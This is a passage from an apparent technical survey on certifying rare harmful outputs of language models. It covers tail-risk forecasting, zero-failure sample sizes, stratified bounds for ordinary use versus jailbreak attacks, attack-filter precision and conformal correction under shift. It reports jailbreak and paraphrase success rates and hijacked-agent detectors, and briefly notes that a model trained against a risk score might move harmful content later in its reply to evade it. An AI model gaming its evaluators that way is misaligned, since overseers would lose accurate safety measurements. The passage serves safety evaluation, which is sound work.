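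If the harm rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63% over a million queries and 99.995% over ten million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that at this rate a service with a million queries a day would average one harmful output a day. People send language models billions of queries a day.

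The average of one a day holds even if the failures are dependent, but the 63% chance of any harm does not. Suppose the million queries arrive as 1,000 batches of 1,000 identical requests, and the model always answers identical requests the same way. The chance of any harm falls to about 0.1%, but if harm occurs, it occurs 1,000 times.

Ordinary testing can't establish a safety guarantee for a large deployment. To promise at most a 5% chance of any harm in n queries, a developer needs a harm rate below about 0.051/n. By the zero-failure formula, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 58n trials without a harmful output, which is 58 times the size of the deployment. Past deployments provide little evidence either. Even if releases were independent draws from one population, twelve without a catastrophe would only show that the chance of one in the next release is below 22%.

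### Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled output shows the unwanted behavior, to learn more than whether the query passed or failed. This is the h(x) of earlier sections. Many queries that look safe have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sampled one output per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000.

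The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries in the deployment.

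Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores will lie close to such a line. If they do, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, so the line predicts a highest probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, among 10,000 queries and about 5% among a million.

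Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behavior when each gets a single output.

Only aggregate risk describes a whole deployment. It can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

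Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

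Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. The average error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for an error by a large factor.

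Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and study only the effect of having more queries. They hope that past queries or a small beta test will often be representative, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model. The forecast therefore depends on the same linking assumption as an ordinary certificate, and also on the line staying straight far beyond the test data.

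### How the forecasts have done since

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The true worst case was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

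These factors come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues used. Larger tests can produce the opposite error. For a similar score on one of the eleven models, Schwarzer and Niekum's average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. The evidence so far supports using the method as a rough warning, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

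A more basic problem is that the test may miss a rare and much riskier kind of input. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary inputs, and extending the line through those scores doesn't predict the risk from the rare ones. This can happen even when test and deployment inputs are independent draws from the same population, so exchangeability alone doesn't make the forecast reliable.

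If the two populations differ, a close overall match between them gives little assurance about the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by common measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst case if the deployment is large enough. A riskier group that makes up 2 in every n inputs barely changes the distribution but will probably appear in a deployment of n inputs.

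Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. On toxic WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 with little change to the model. Training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful, since a model might learn to put the harmful content later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

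### Guarantees for a single prompt

The single-prompt certificates mentioned in the first section avoid the problem of predicting what users will write.

Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total probability of harmful output. In one experiment, random sampling from a small Llama model produced no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on that probability. With the same computing budget, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. A lower bound like this can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

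*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a response breaks a fixed rule. Its program builds a tree of possible responses, one token (word fragment) at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each finished response against the rule. If the finished responses that obey the rule have a total probability of 70%, and those that break it have 5%, the remaining 25% is unresolved, so the probability of breaking the rule must lie between 5% and 30%. The method needs the model's exact probabilities and takes a lot of computation for long answers, so the main experiments used responses of at most 32 tokens.

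However, small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions without trying to defeat any safeguards. One rewording of a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

They also used such probabilities to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the setup was favorable. They divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random into test and deployment sets, so for almost every deployment query, the test set contained another rewording of the same question.

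Wadhwa and colleagues extend their method to a population of prompts. They draw 300 prompts at random, calculate bounds for each, and call a prompt risky if the model breaks a given rule more than 10% of the time. In a privacy test, the rule was not to reveal any of 3,294 real email addresses. For each of five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the population were risky, at 95% confidence.

Each trial in this certificate is a prompt, so the certificate only loosely limits the rate per response. If 42% of prompts break the rule more than 10% of the time, at least 4.2% of responses break it. Even a certificate that 99% of prompts break the rule at most 10% of the time would allow up to 10.9% of responses to break it. The population is also narrow, since every prompt in the privacy test combines one of 50 basic requests with an adversarial instruction.

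### How many trials a rare harm needs

Kaur calculates how many independent trials without a harmful output are needed for claims of different strengths:

| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
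| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare an unsafe model with the stated harm rate to an acceptable one with half that rate. The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every claim in the table at a harm rate of 1 in 100 but for none at 1 in 10,000. When harms are rare, a clean result is also weaker evidence than a failure. At 1 in 10,000, finding one harmful output among 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence as finding none.

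Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an example of a feasible limit. A clean test of that size can't even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and it can't meet the 5% standard in the second row below about 3 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The rate limits would be ten times lower for a developer that can replay a million independent conversations, but any number of trials leaves some rates too low to certify.

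The table counts independent trials in the same unit as the promise. If test prompts come in families with a design effect of 3.5, the developer needs roughly 105,000 prompts to get the equivalent of 29,956 independent trials. If the promise is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 users will be harmed in a year, the developer would have to follow 29,956 users for a year and find that none were harmed, which is impossible before release.

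Targeted sampling can reduce these numbers when the evaluator knows the population exactly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on the inputs most likely to cause failures, then corrects for testing them more often than they occur. It found that failure rates differed by up to 2.4 times among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behavior occurs by sampling in stages. They find the prompts that cause the worst behavior in a first sample, generate more like them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model writes excessively long replies.

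Their calculation works because they defined the population themselves, by turning random numbers into strings of text. They warn that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

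## How can one guarantee cover ordinary use and attacks together?

A live service receives ordinary requests and attacks through the same channel, and its operator may want a single limit on the harm from both. The weighted average from the first section provides one if the operator knows how common attacks are:

R = (1 − ε) × R_nat + ε × R_adv

Here R_nat and R_adv are the rates of harm in ordinary conversations and in attacks, and ε is the fraction of all conversations that are attacks. Suppose a model causes harm in 0.05% of ordinary conversations and in 20% of attacks.

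| Attack share ε | Overall harm rate R | Share of the harm that comes from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 80% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 98% |

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, ordinary use causes most of the harm, and the developer can do the most good by improving the model's everyday behavior. Attacks cause most of the harm once they exceed about 1 conversation in 400.

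Rearranging the formula gives the largest attack share at which a promise still holds. If the developer promises a harm rate of at most T, then ε must not exceed

(T − R_nat) / (R_adv − R_nat)

For a promise of fewer than 1 in 500, this limit is about 0.75%.

### The safer model can depend on the attack share

Suppose a company is choosing between two models. Model A causes harm in 0.02% of ordinary conversations and 30% of attacks, while model B causes harm in 0.10% of ordinary conversations and 10% of attacks. If 0.1% of conversations are attacks, the overall harm rate is 0.05% for A and 0.11% for B. If 1% are attacks, the rate is 0.32% for A and 0.20% for B, so B is now safer.

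The two models are equally safe when

ε = (A's advantage on natural traffic) / (A's advantage on natural traffic + B's advantage on attacks)

which is 0.08 / (0.08 + 20), or about 0.4%. The crossover comes at such a low attack share because the gap between the models is 250 times as large on attacks as on ordinary use. A company with an internal tool that few people attack might reasonably choose A, while a public chatbot might need B.

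### Certifying each stratum separately

The formula uses true harm rates, but testers have only samples. A stratum is a subgroup of inputs that an evaluator samples and reports separately. Stratified certification turns a test of each stratum into a limit on the overall rate:

1. **Define the strata.** They must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole population, so the evaluator needs a rule that assigns borderline requests to one stratum.
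2. **Sample each stratum.** The natural sample might be random conversations from a log, and the adversarial sample might be fresh campaigns by a named attacker.
3. **Share out the allowed error.** A 95% certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong. If each of two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni method.
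4. **Bound each harm rate.** With no failures in n trials, the limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).
5. **Combine the limits.** Put them into the mixture formula in place of R_nat and R_adv.

If a sample contains failures, the evaluator can use the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest failure rate at which there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For example, three failures in 300 trials give a limit of 2.9%. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) shows that this limit reduces to the zero-failure formula when there are no failures.

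*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) divides the allowed chance of error in this way to certify upper limits on two error rates for a policy on when a model should decline to answer. Each limit was allowed a 5% chance of being wrong. There were no errors in the 41 cases used for one rate or the 22 used for the other, which gave limits of 7% and 13% respectively.

Now suppose testers find no failures in 30,000 natural conversations and 300 attack campaigns. The limit is 0.0123% for natural conversations, or about 1 in 8,100, and 1.22% for attack campaigns, or about 1 in 82. The combined limit depends on ε:

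| Attack share ε | Combined 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0135% |
| 1% | 0.024% |
| 10% | 0.13% |

A simple random sample of mixed traffic would give a tighter limit. With 1% attacks, 30,300 random conversations without a failure would give a limit of 0.0099%. The stratified limit is about 2.5 times as high, mostly because it allows for both harm rates to be at their upper limits at once. But stratifying gives the developer a separate limit for each stratum, and the developer can recalculate the total for any attack share without more testing. Before release, there is also no mixed traffic to sample.

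The developer can avoid splitting the error by committing in advance to issue the certificate only if both samples are clean. If either true rate is above its limit, that sample has less than a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of wrongly issuing the certificate is also below 5%. The two limits then fall to 0.010% and 0.99%. But a single failure in either sample leaves the developer with no certificate.

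The limit for each stratum doesn't depend on what share of inputs are attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this property to certify a guardrail, a model that screens inputs for attacks. The paper separates malicious from benign examples and uses only the malicious ones to bound the rate of missed attacks. Those examples must be independent draws from the population of malicious inputs, but the ratio of malicious to benign examples doesn't have to be realistic.

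The judge, the model that grades the outputs, may also make different mistakes in each stratum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the judge's error rates separately for each stratum before combining the failure rates. Its strata group outputs by how confident the judge is, but the same reasoning applies to strata that separate ordinary use from attacks, because a judge that is reliable on everyday chat may be much less reliable on a disguised request for malware.

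### Putting conversations and campaigns in one unit

The worked example combines a rate per conversation with a rate per campaign, which requires a further assumption. The simplest is that every attack campaign takes place within one conversation. Each trial is then a conversation, and ε is the share of conversations that are attacks.

If campaigns run over several conversations, the 1.22% limit still applies per conversation as long as every campaign has the same number of conversations. A failed campaign contains no harmful conversations, so even if every conversation in a successful campaign is harmful, the share of attack conversations that end in harm can't exceed the share of campaigns that succeed.

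This may not hold if persistent attackers succeed more often. Suppose 1% of campaigns last 1,000 conversations and always succeed, while the rest last one conversation and always fail. Then 1% of campaigns succeed, but 91% of attack conversations belong to those campaigns, and all of those conversations could be harmful.

Another solution is to count each campaign as one case and each ordinary conversation as one case, which changes ε. If 1% of conversations are attacks and each campaign takes 100 of them, only about 1 case in 9,900 is a campaign. The attack share is then 1% of conversations but about 0.01% of cases, so any quoted attack share needs a unit.

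### How many tests each stratum should get

Copying the proportions of live traffic is often inefficient. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the variance of a stratified estimate. When the samples are small compared with the population, it is approximately

the sum, over all strata, of w² × S² / n

where w is the stratum's share of traffic, S² the variance of outcomes within it and n the number of tests. For a harm rate p, S² is close to p(1 − p). The rule that minimizes this variance for a fixed number of tests is called Neyman allocation, and it makes n proportional to w × S.

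Suppose a model has a harm rate of 0.05% in ordinary use and 20% under attack, and attacks make up 1% of inputs. Proportional sampling would use 1% of the tests on attacks, while Neyman allocation would use 15%. With 30,000 tests, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error of the overall harm rate from 0.026 to 0.015 percentage points. The testers must then weight the results by the real proportions of ordinary use and attacks, as Zhao also advises for tests that seek out failures.

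*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also gives a margin of error that holds whatever the failure rates are, and proportional sampling minimizes that margin. In the worked example with 1% attacks, the margin is about 0.78 percentage points, more than 30 times the combined limit of 0.024%. It is this wide because it doesn't narrow when failures are rare, so it is a poor choice for certifying rare harms.

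If testers expect no failures, the best sample sizes are proportional to the square root of each stratum's share. If attacks have a 1% share, about 9% of the tests should be attacks. Finding no failures in 27,500 conversations and 2,800 campaigns would give a combined limit of 0.0146%, compared with 0.024% for 30,000 and 300. But attack campaigns usually cost more than replayed conversations. If a campaign costs 100 times as much, the best ratio is about 1 campaign to 100 conversations, as in the worked example.

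*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, likewise assigns more tests to strata with large weights and high variation. It requires auditors to set the number of tests in each stratum using a pilot study rather than the final results. Otherwise they could keep adding tests to whichever stratum made the outcome look better.

Efficient allocation can undertest a small but important stratum. If the attack share in the example were 0.01%, Neyman allocation would assign only 54 of 30,000 tests to attacks. If a pilot found no successful attacks, the estimated variance in that stratum would be zero, and a naive version of the rule would then assign it no more tests. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which adjusts the allocation as results arrive, warns that optimizing a single average can leave little testing for groups that matter for safety, and recommends a minimum number of tests for every stratum.

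### When nobody knows the attack share

There are few public figures for the share of real inputs that are attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that defenders rarely know precisely how common attacks are. The closest public figures may be the rates of flagged user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These rates measure harmful content rather than attacks, but they differed about eightfold between two models, so one model's attack share may be a poor guide to another's.

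A developer could estimate ε by running an attack detector over its logs, but false alarms inflate the count, as they do when a judge scores rare attack successes. The developer can correct for them with

ε = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction is sensitive to small errors. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are attacks, and the detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary conversations. If the developer believes the false alarm rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true share.

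Human review of a random sample is more reliable if reviewers can recognize attacks, but it adds a third source of error to the certificate. Suppose reviewers find 20 attacks in 10,000 conversations, and the developer divides the 5% chance of error equally among the limits on ε, R_nat and R_adv. The upper limit on ε is then about 0.32%, and the combined limit on harm is 0.018%.

Without such a sample, the developer can assume a range for ε and certify the total at the top of that range. In the worked example, an assumed maximum of 1% gives a total of 0.024%, and 10% gives 0.13%. This single figure is easy to compare with a legal or contractual threshold, but someone has to justify the assumed maximum, and attackers can exceed it after release.

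A worst-stratum guarantee doesn't require knowing what share of inputs are attacks. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so the overall harm rate in the worked example is at most 1.22% for any mix of the two strata. This bound still holds if attacks of the kind tested suddenly become more common, but it may not hold if new methods raise the harm rate within the attack stratum.

Covering both makes the promise much weaker, with a limit about 100 times the one for natural traffic alone. To promise a rate below 1 in 10,000 under any mix, the developer would need almost 37,000 clean campaigns with the error split in two. If attacks on the best available model succeed 20% of the time, no amount of testing can support a worst-stratum promise below 20%. The rule can also lead to the wrong choice of model for a service with few attackers. In the earlier example, it always ranks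 model B above model A, although A causes less harm when the attack share is below 0.4%.

The developer can also publish the two limits without a combined figure, stating that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 8,100 ordinary conversations and fewer than 1 in 82 attack campaigns. Each customer can then apply its own attack share. This fits Zhao's separation of reliability from security, but a regulator would have to set two thresholds, and a buyer choosing between A and B would still have to estimate ε.

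### Changing only the mix of tasks

An operational profile usually has more than two entries. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, from November 2025, introduces HIP-LLM, a method for estimating how reliably a model performs under a stated profile. It works in four steps:

1. The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains.
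2. The number of correct answers in each subdomain gives an estimate of the success rate there. Results from one subdomain also inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when a subdomain has few tests.
3. The assessor weights the success rates by how often each kind of task occurs and adds them up.
4. The assessor repeats the calculation under a range of prior beliefs about the model and reports the range of results.

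The researchers then varied only the weights in the reasoning domain. It consists of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of high-school reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2% appeared in the first section, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Simple weighted averages of these scores give the following failure rates:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
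|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

HIP-LLM's full estimates moved in the same way, with a large shift for GPT-4o and a small one for Sonnet. The shift equals the change in weight multiplied by the gap between the two success rates. That gap is 36 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 for Sonnet. An error in the profile therefore matters less for a model whose two success rates are close. Likewise, making attacks less successful makes the overall guarantee less sensitive to a wrong value of ε.

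The researchers also tested the effect of a wrong profile on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. They compared the true profile with one that contained errors of up to 20% and one that followed the dataset sizes. All the central estimates were within about 1.6 percentage points of the true rate. With large samples, the three simpler methods did worse with the true profile than with either wrong one, so chance probably mattered more than the profile. This is only weak evidence that wrong profiles are harmless, because GPT-4o's results show that the effect can be large.

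The paper reports that every model has an 80% to 87% chance of success on its next task, with GPT-4o close behind Sonnet, but the paper's accuracies and weights imply about 68% for GPT-4o. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion about changing the profile, which follows from the accuracies alone.

HIP-LLM also accepts a probability distribution for the weights when future use is uncertain. Applied to attacks, this would replace a range for ε with an average over it. If attack shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10% seemed equally likely, the model with harm rates of 0.05% in ordinary use and 20% under attack would have an expected harm rate of about 0.8%. Most of that comes from the 10% case, so the result depends mainly on how likely the assessor considers the highest value. HIP-LLM does not cover attackers, and it assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which rules out many uses of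 AI agents.

### A certificate for a mixture does not cover its parts

Separate limits for natural and adversarial traffic support a limit for any mixture of them, but a limit for a mixture doesn't support the same limit for each part. Lamb and colleagues (November 2026) certify judge models on datasets including Egida, which consists of jailbreak attempts and the replies of ten open-weight models. The certificate limits the judge's error rate over this mixture of replies, and they state that it does not transfer to any single model. If the ten models supplied equal numbers of replies and the certified limit were 10%, the judge could stay within the limit while being wrong about every reply from one model and right about all the others.

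If a mixture of inputs has a harm rate of at most r, any part that makes up a share w of the mixture has a harm rate of at most r/w. Suppose a developer certifies that traffic containing 0.1% attacks has a harm rate of at most 0.01%. The harm rate on attacks could still be as high as 10%. If attacks made up only 0.01% of the traffic, it could be 100%, so the certificate would provide no information about how well the model resists attacks.

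The same problem affects a business customer whose traffic differs from the average, even if the sample included its conversations. The customer would need a new certificate. According to Lamb and colleagues, this takes one pass over labelled examples from the new population if the judge is already trained.

### Populations that the certifier constructs

An evaluator who can't sample real attacks can define an artificial population and sample that exactly. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations that might lead a model to give catastrophic answers, such as help with serious attacks. Its method, C3LLM, connects related questions in a graph and generates each conversation by moving at random from one question to another. A sample of these conversations gives upper and lower limits on the model's failure rate. In one setting, the lower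 limit for DeepSeek-R1 was above 70%.

In a very small example from *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such certificates, an evaluator writes seven harmful questions and connects them in a graph. Each test conversation visits three of them, and in one version the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last one. If no question repeats, the graph allows at most 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences. Even a rigorous certificate for those sequences doesn't limit how often the model could fail on an eighth question.

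Wadhwa and colleagues, whose privacy test appeared in the last section, built similar populations for insecure code and toxic text, with 100 to 200 adversarial contexts for each basic request. They certified these minimum shares of risky prompts (those on which the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time) at 95% confidence:

- For toxic text, the minimum was 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B, but between 83% and 90% for the other three models.
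- For insecure code, it was at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.
- For privacy, the five models' intervals overlapped, so the test could not rank them.

With a constructed population, the draws are independent by design, other researchers can repeat the test, and the evaluator can compare models on identical terms. A high lower limit on the failure rate is useful without any assumption about real attackers, because it shows that a known set of prompts makes the model fail often. A low upper limit is much harder to apply to a live service, because real attackers choose different questions and frequencies from those the evaluator chose.

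A constructed population of attacks can replace the adversarial stratum in the mixture formula only if real attackers succeed no more often than the constructed attacks do. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that organizations adopting a model recompute the certificate for the prompts they expect to serve. That would help more with ordinary use, which an organization can observe, than with attackers it hasn't yet met.

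### Why filters raise more false alarms when attacks are rare

Many services reduce R_adv by adding a filter that blocks suspected attacks. The attack share then affects ordinary users too, because it determines how many of the blocked conversations were really attacks. This fraction is called the filter's precision. By Bayes' rule,

precision = (ε × d) / (ε × d + (1 − ε) × f)

where d is the share of attacks that the filter detects and f is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* works through 100,000 hypothetical interactions with a defence that stops 90% of attacks:

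| Attack share | Ordinary interactions wrongly flagged | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47.4% |

The first two rows use the same defence, but when attacks become ten times rarer, false alarms rise from about one to eleven per attack stopped. To restore the original precision, the developer has to cut the false alarm rate tenfold.

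Real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an agent. One scored 0.879 on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above other cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. If 0.1% were attacks, precision would fall to 0.4%. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

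Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary agent runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If it caught 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of runs, its precision would be about 12% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% when they were all hard negatives. A filter that works well for a general chatbot might therefore perform badly for a security company whose staff regularly discuss malware.

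For the model with harm rates of 0.05% and 20%, a filter with d = 90% and f = 1% would reduce R_adv to 2%, assuming that it catches successful attacks as easily as failed ones. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the overall harm rate would fall from 0.25% to 0.07%, with 5.5 false alarms for each harm prevented. If 0.1% are attacks, it would fall only from 0.07% to 0.05%, with about 55 false alarms for each harm prevented.

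How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm being prevented and the interruption each alarm causes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a call to confirm a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Checking only high-stakes steps like these transfers can also improve precision, because attacks are likely to be more common among them.

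A harm rate alone would not reflect these drawbacks, since a filter that blocked every conversation would reduce the rate to zero. A guarantee for a filtered service therefore also needs to limit how often the filter interrupts ordinary users. The natural stratum can be used to estimate this frequency precisely. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 independent ordinary conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points.

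## Can a guarantee be corrected when real inputs differ from the tested ones?

If only the shares of known strata change, a developer can put the new shares into the mixture formula. Usually the inputs within each stratum change as well, and nobody knows exactly how. Statisticians have worked out corrections for several such cases. Each replaces exchangeability with another assumption, so it is useful only if that assumption is easier to defend than exchangeability.

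Many of the corrections come from research on conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into "safe" and several kinds of harm, and its developer wants 90% coverage:

1. The developer runs the classifier on 99 messages with known labels and scores each message by how implausible the classifier finds its true label.
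2. The 90th smallest of these scores becomes the threshold.
3. For a new message, the set contains every label that scores at or below the threshold. If the set has several labels or none, the developer can send the message to a human reviewer.

If all 100 messages are exchangeable, the new message's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be large. The guarantee can fail if the new message comes from a different population.

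### Three kinds of shift

- **Input shift** (also called covariate shift) changes how often each input occurs, but each input still leads to harm as often as before. P(x) changes and h(x) does not. For example, a chatbot receives more tax questions in the weeks before a filing deadline.
- **Class shift** (also called label shift) makes whole classes of input more or less common, while the inputs within each class look the same. For example, attacks rise from 1% to 5% of traffic but use the same methods.
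- **Outcome shift** changes how often the same input leads to harm, so h(x) itself changes. A new system prompt can do this.

Whether a change is an input shift or an outcome shift depends partly on what the evaluator records as x. A new jailbreak doesn't change how a fixed model responds to any particular text, so it is an input shift if x is the full text. If x is only the topic, the same jailbreak is an outcome shift, because chemistry questions now lead to harm more often.

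### Reweighting the test results

Input shift has a simple correction in principle. Let w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the number of times more common an input is in deployment than in the test. If h stays the same, then

R_P = E_Q[w × h]

so the evaluator can estimate the deployment rate by giving each test result the weight w. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of a test and 50% of real use. Each medical question gets a weight of 25 and every other question a weight of about 0.51. If the model fails on one of 10 medical questions and none of 490 others, the unweighted failure rate is 0.2% and the weighted rate is 5%.

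The weighted rate is much less certain, because it depends mostly on 10 questions. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives about 39 for these 500 questions.

After a clean test, weighting alone is no help, since any weighted average of zeros is zero. The developer needs an upper bound. If w never exceeds some number B, then

R_P ≤ B × R_Q

With B = 100, the 0.57% bound from 520 clean prompts becomes 57%, which is useless. The bound is exact when all the failures fall on the inputs with the largest weight. In the first section's example, encoded requests had a weight of 20,000, and the harm rate rose by exactly that factor.

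Knowing the weight of every input hardly improves the guarantee. The developer could keep each test prompt with probability w(x)/B, and the kept prompts would then be a sample from P. But if B is 100, only about five of the 520 prompts would remain, and five trials without a failure give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. If deployment contains inputs that the test could never have produced, w is infinite for those inputs and no weighting helps.

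Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, apply the same idea to conformal prediction. Instead of counting all n test scores equally, they give the score of test input i the weight

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The coverage guarantee then holds under input shift if Q can produce everything that P can and the developer knows w, at least up to a constant factor. In an experiment on noise measurements from NASA airfoils with a 90% target, coverage fell to 82.2% after an artificial shift, and weighting with the true w brought it back to 90.8%.

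The formula also includes the new input's own weight. If the 500 test weights add up to 500 and the target is 90%, any input with a weight above about 56 gets a set containing every possible label. The guarantee still holds for such unusual inputs, but only because the set doesn't rule out any label.

### Estimating the weights

For text, nobody knows P and Q well enough to calculate w. A developer can instead train a second classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs and convert its estimated odds into weights. This requires a sample of deployment inputs, but they don't need to be labeled for harm.

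Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four safety classifiers with a 90% coverage target. The weights came from each classifier's embeddings of the texts. These are the results when the inputs changed from harmless prompts to paraphrased harmful ones:

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights |
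|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

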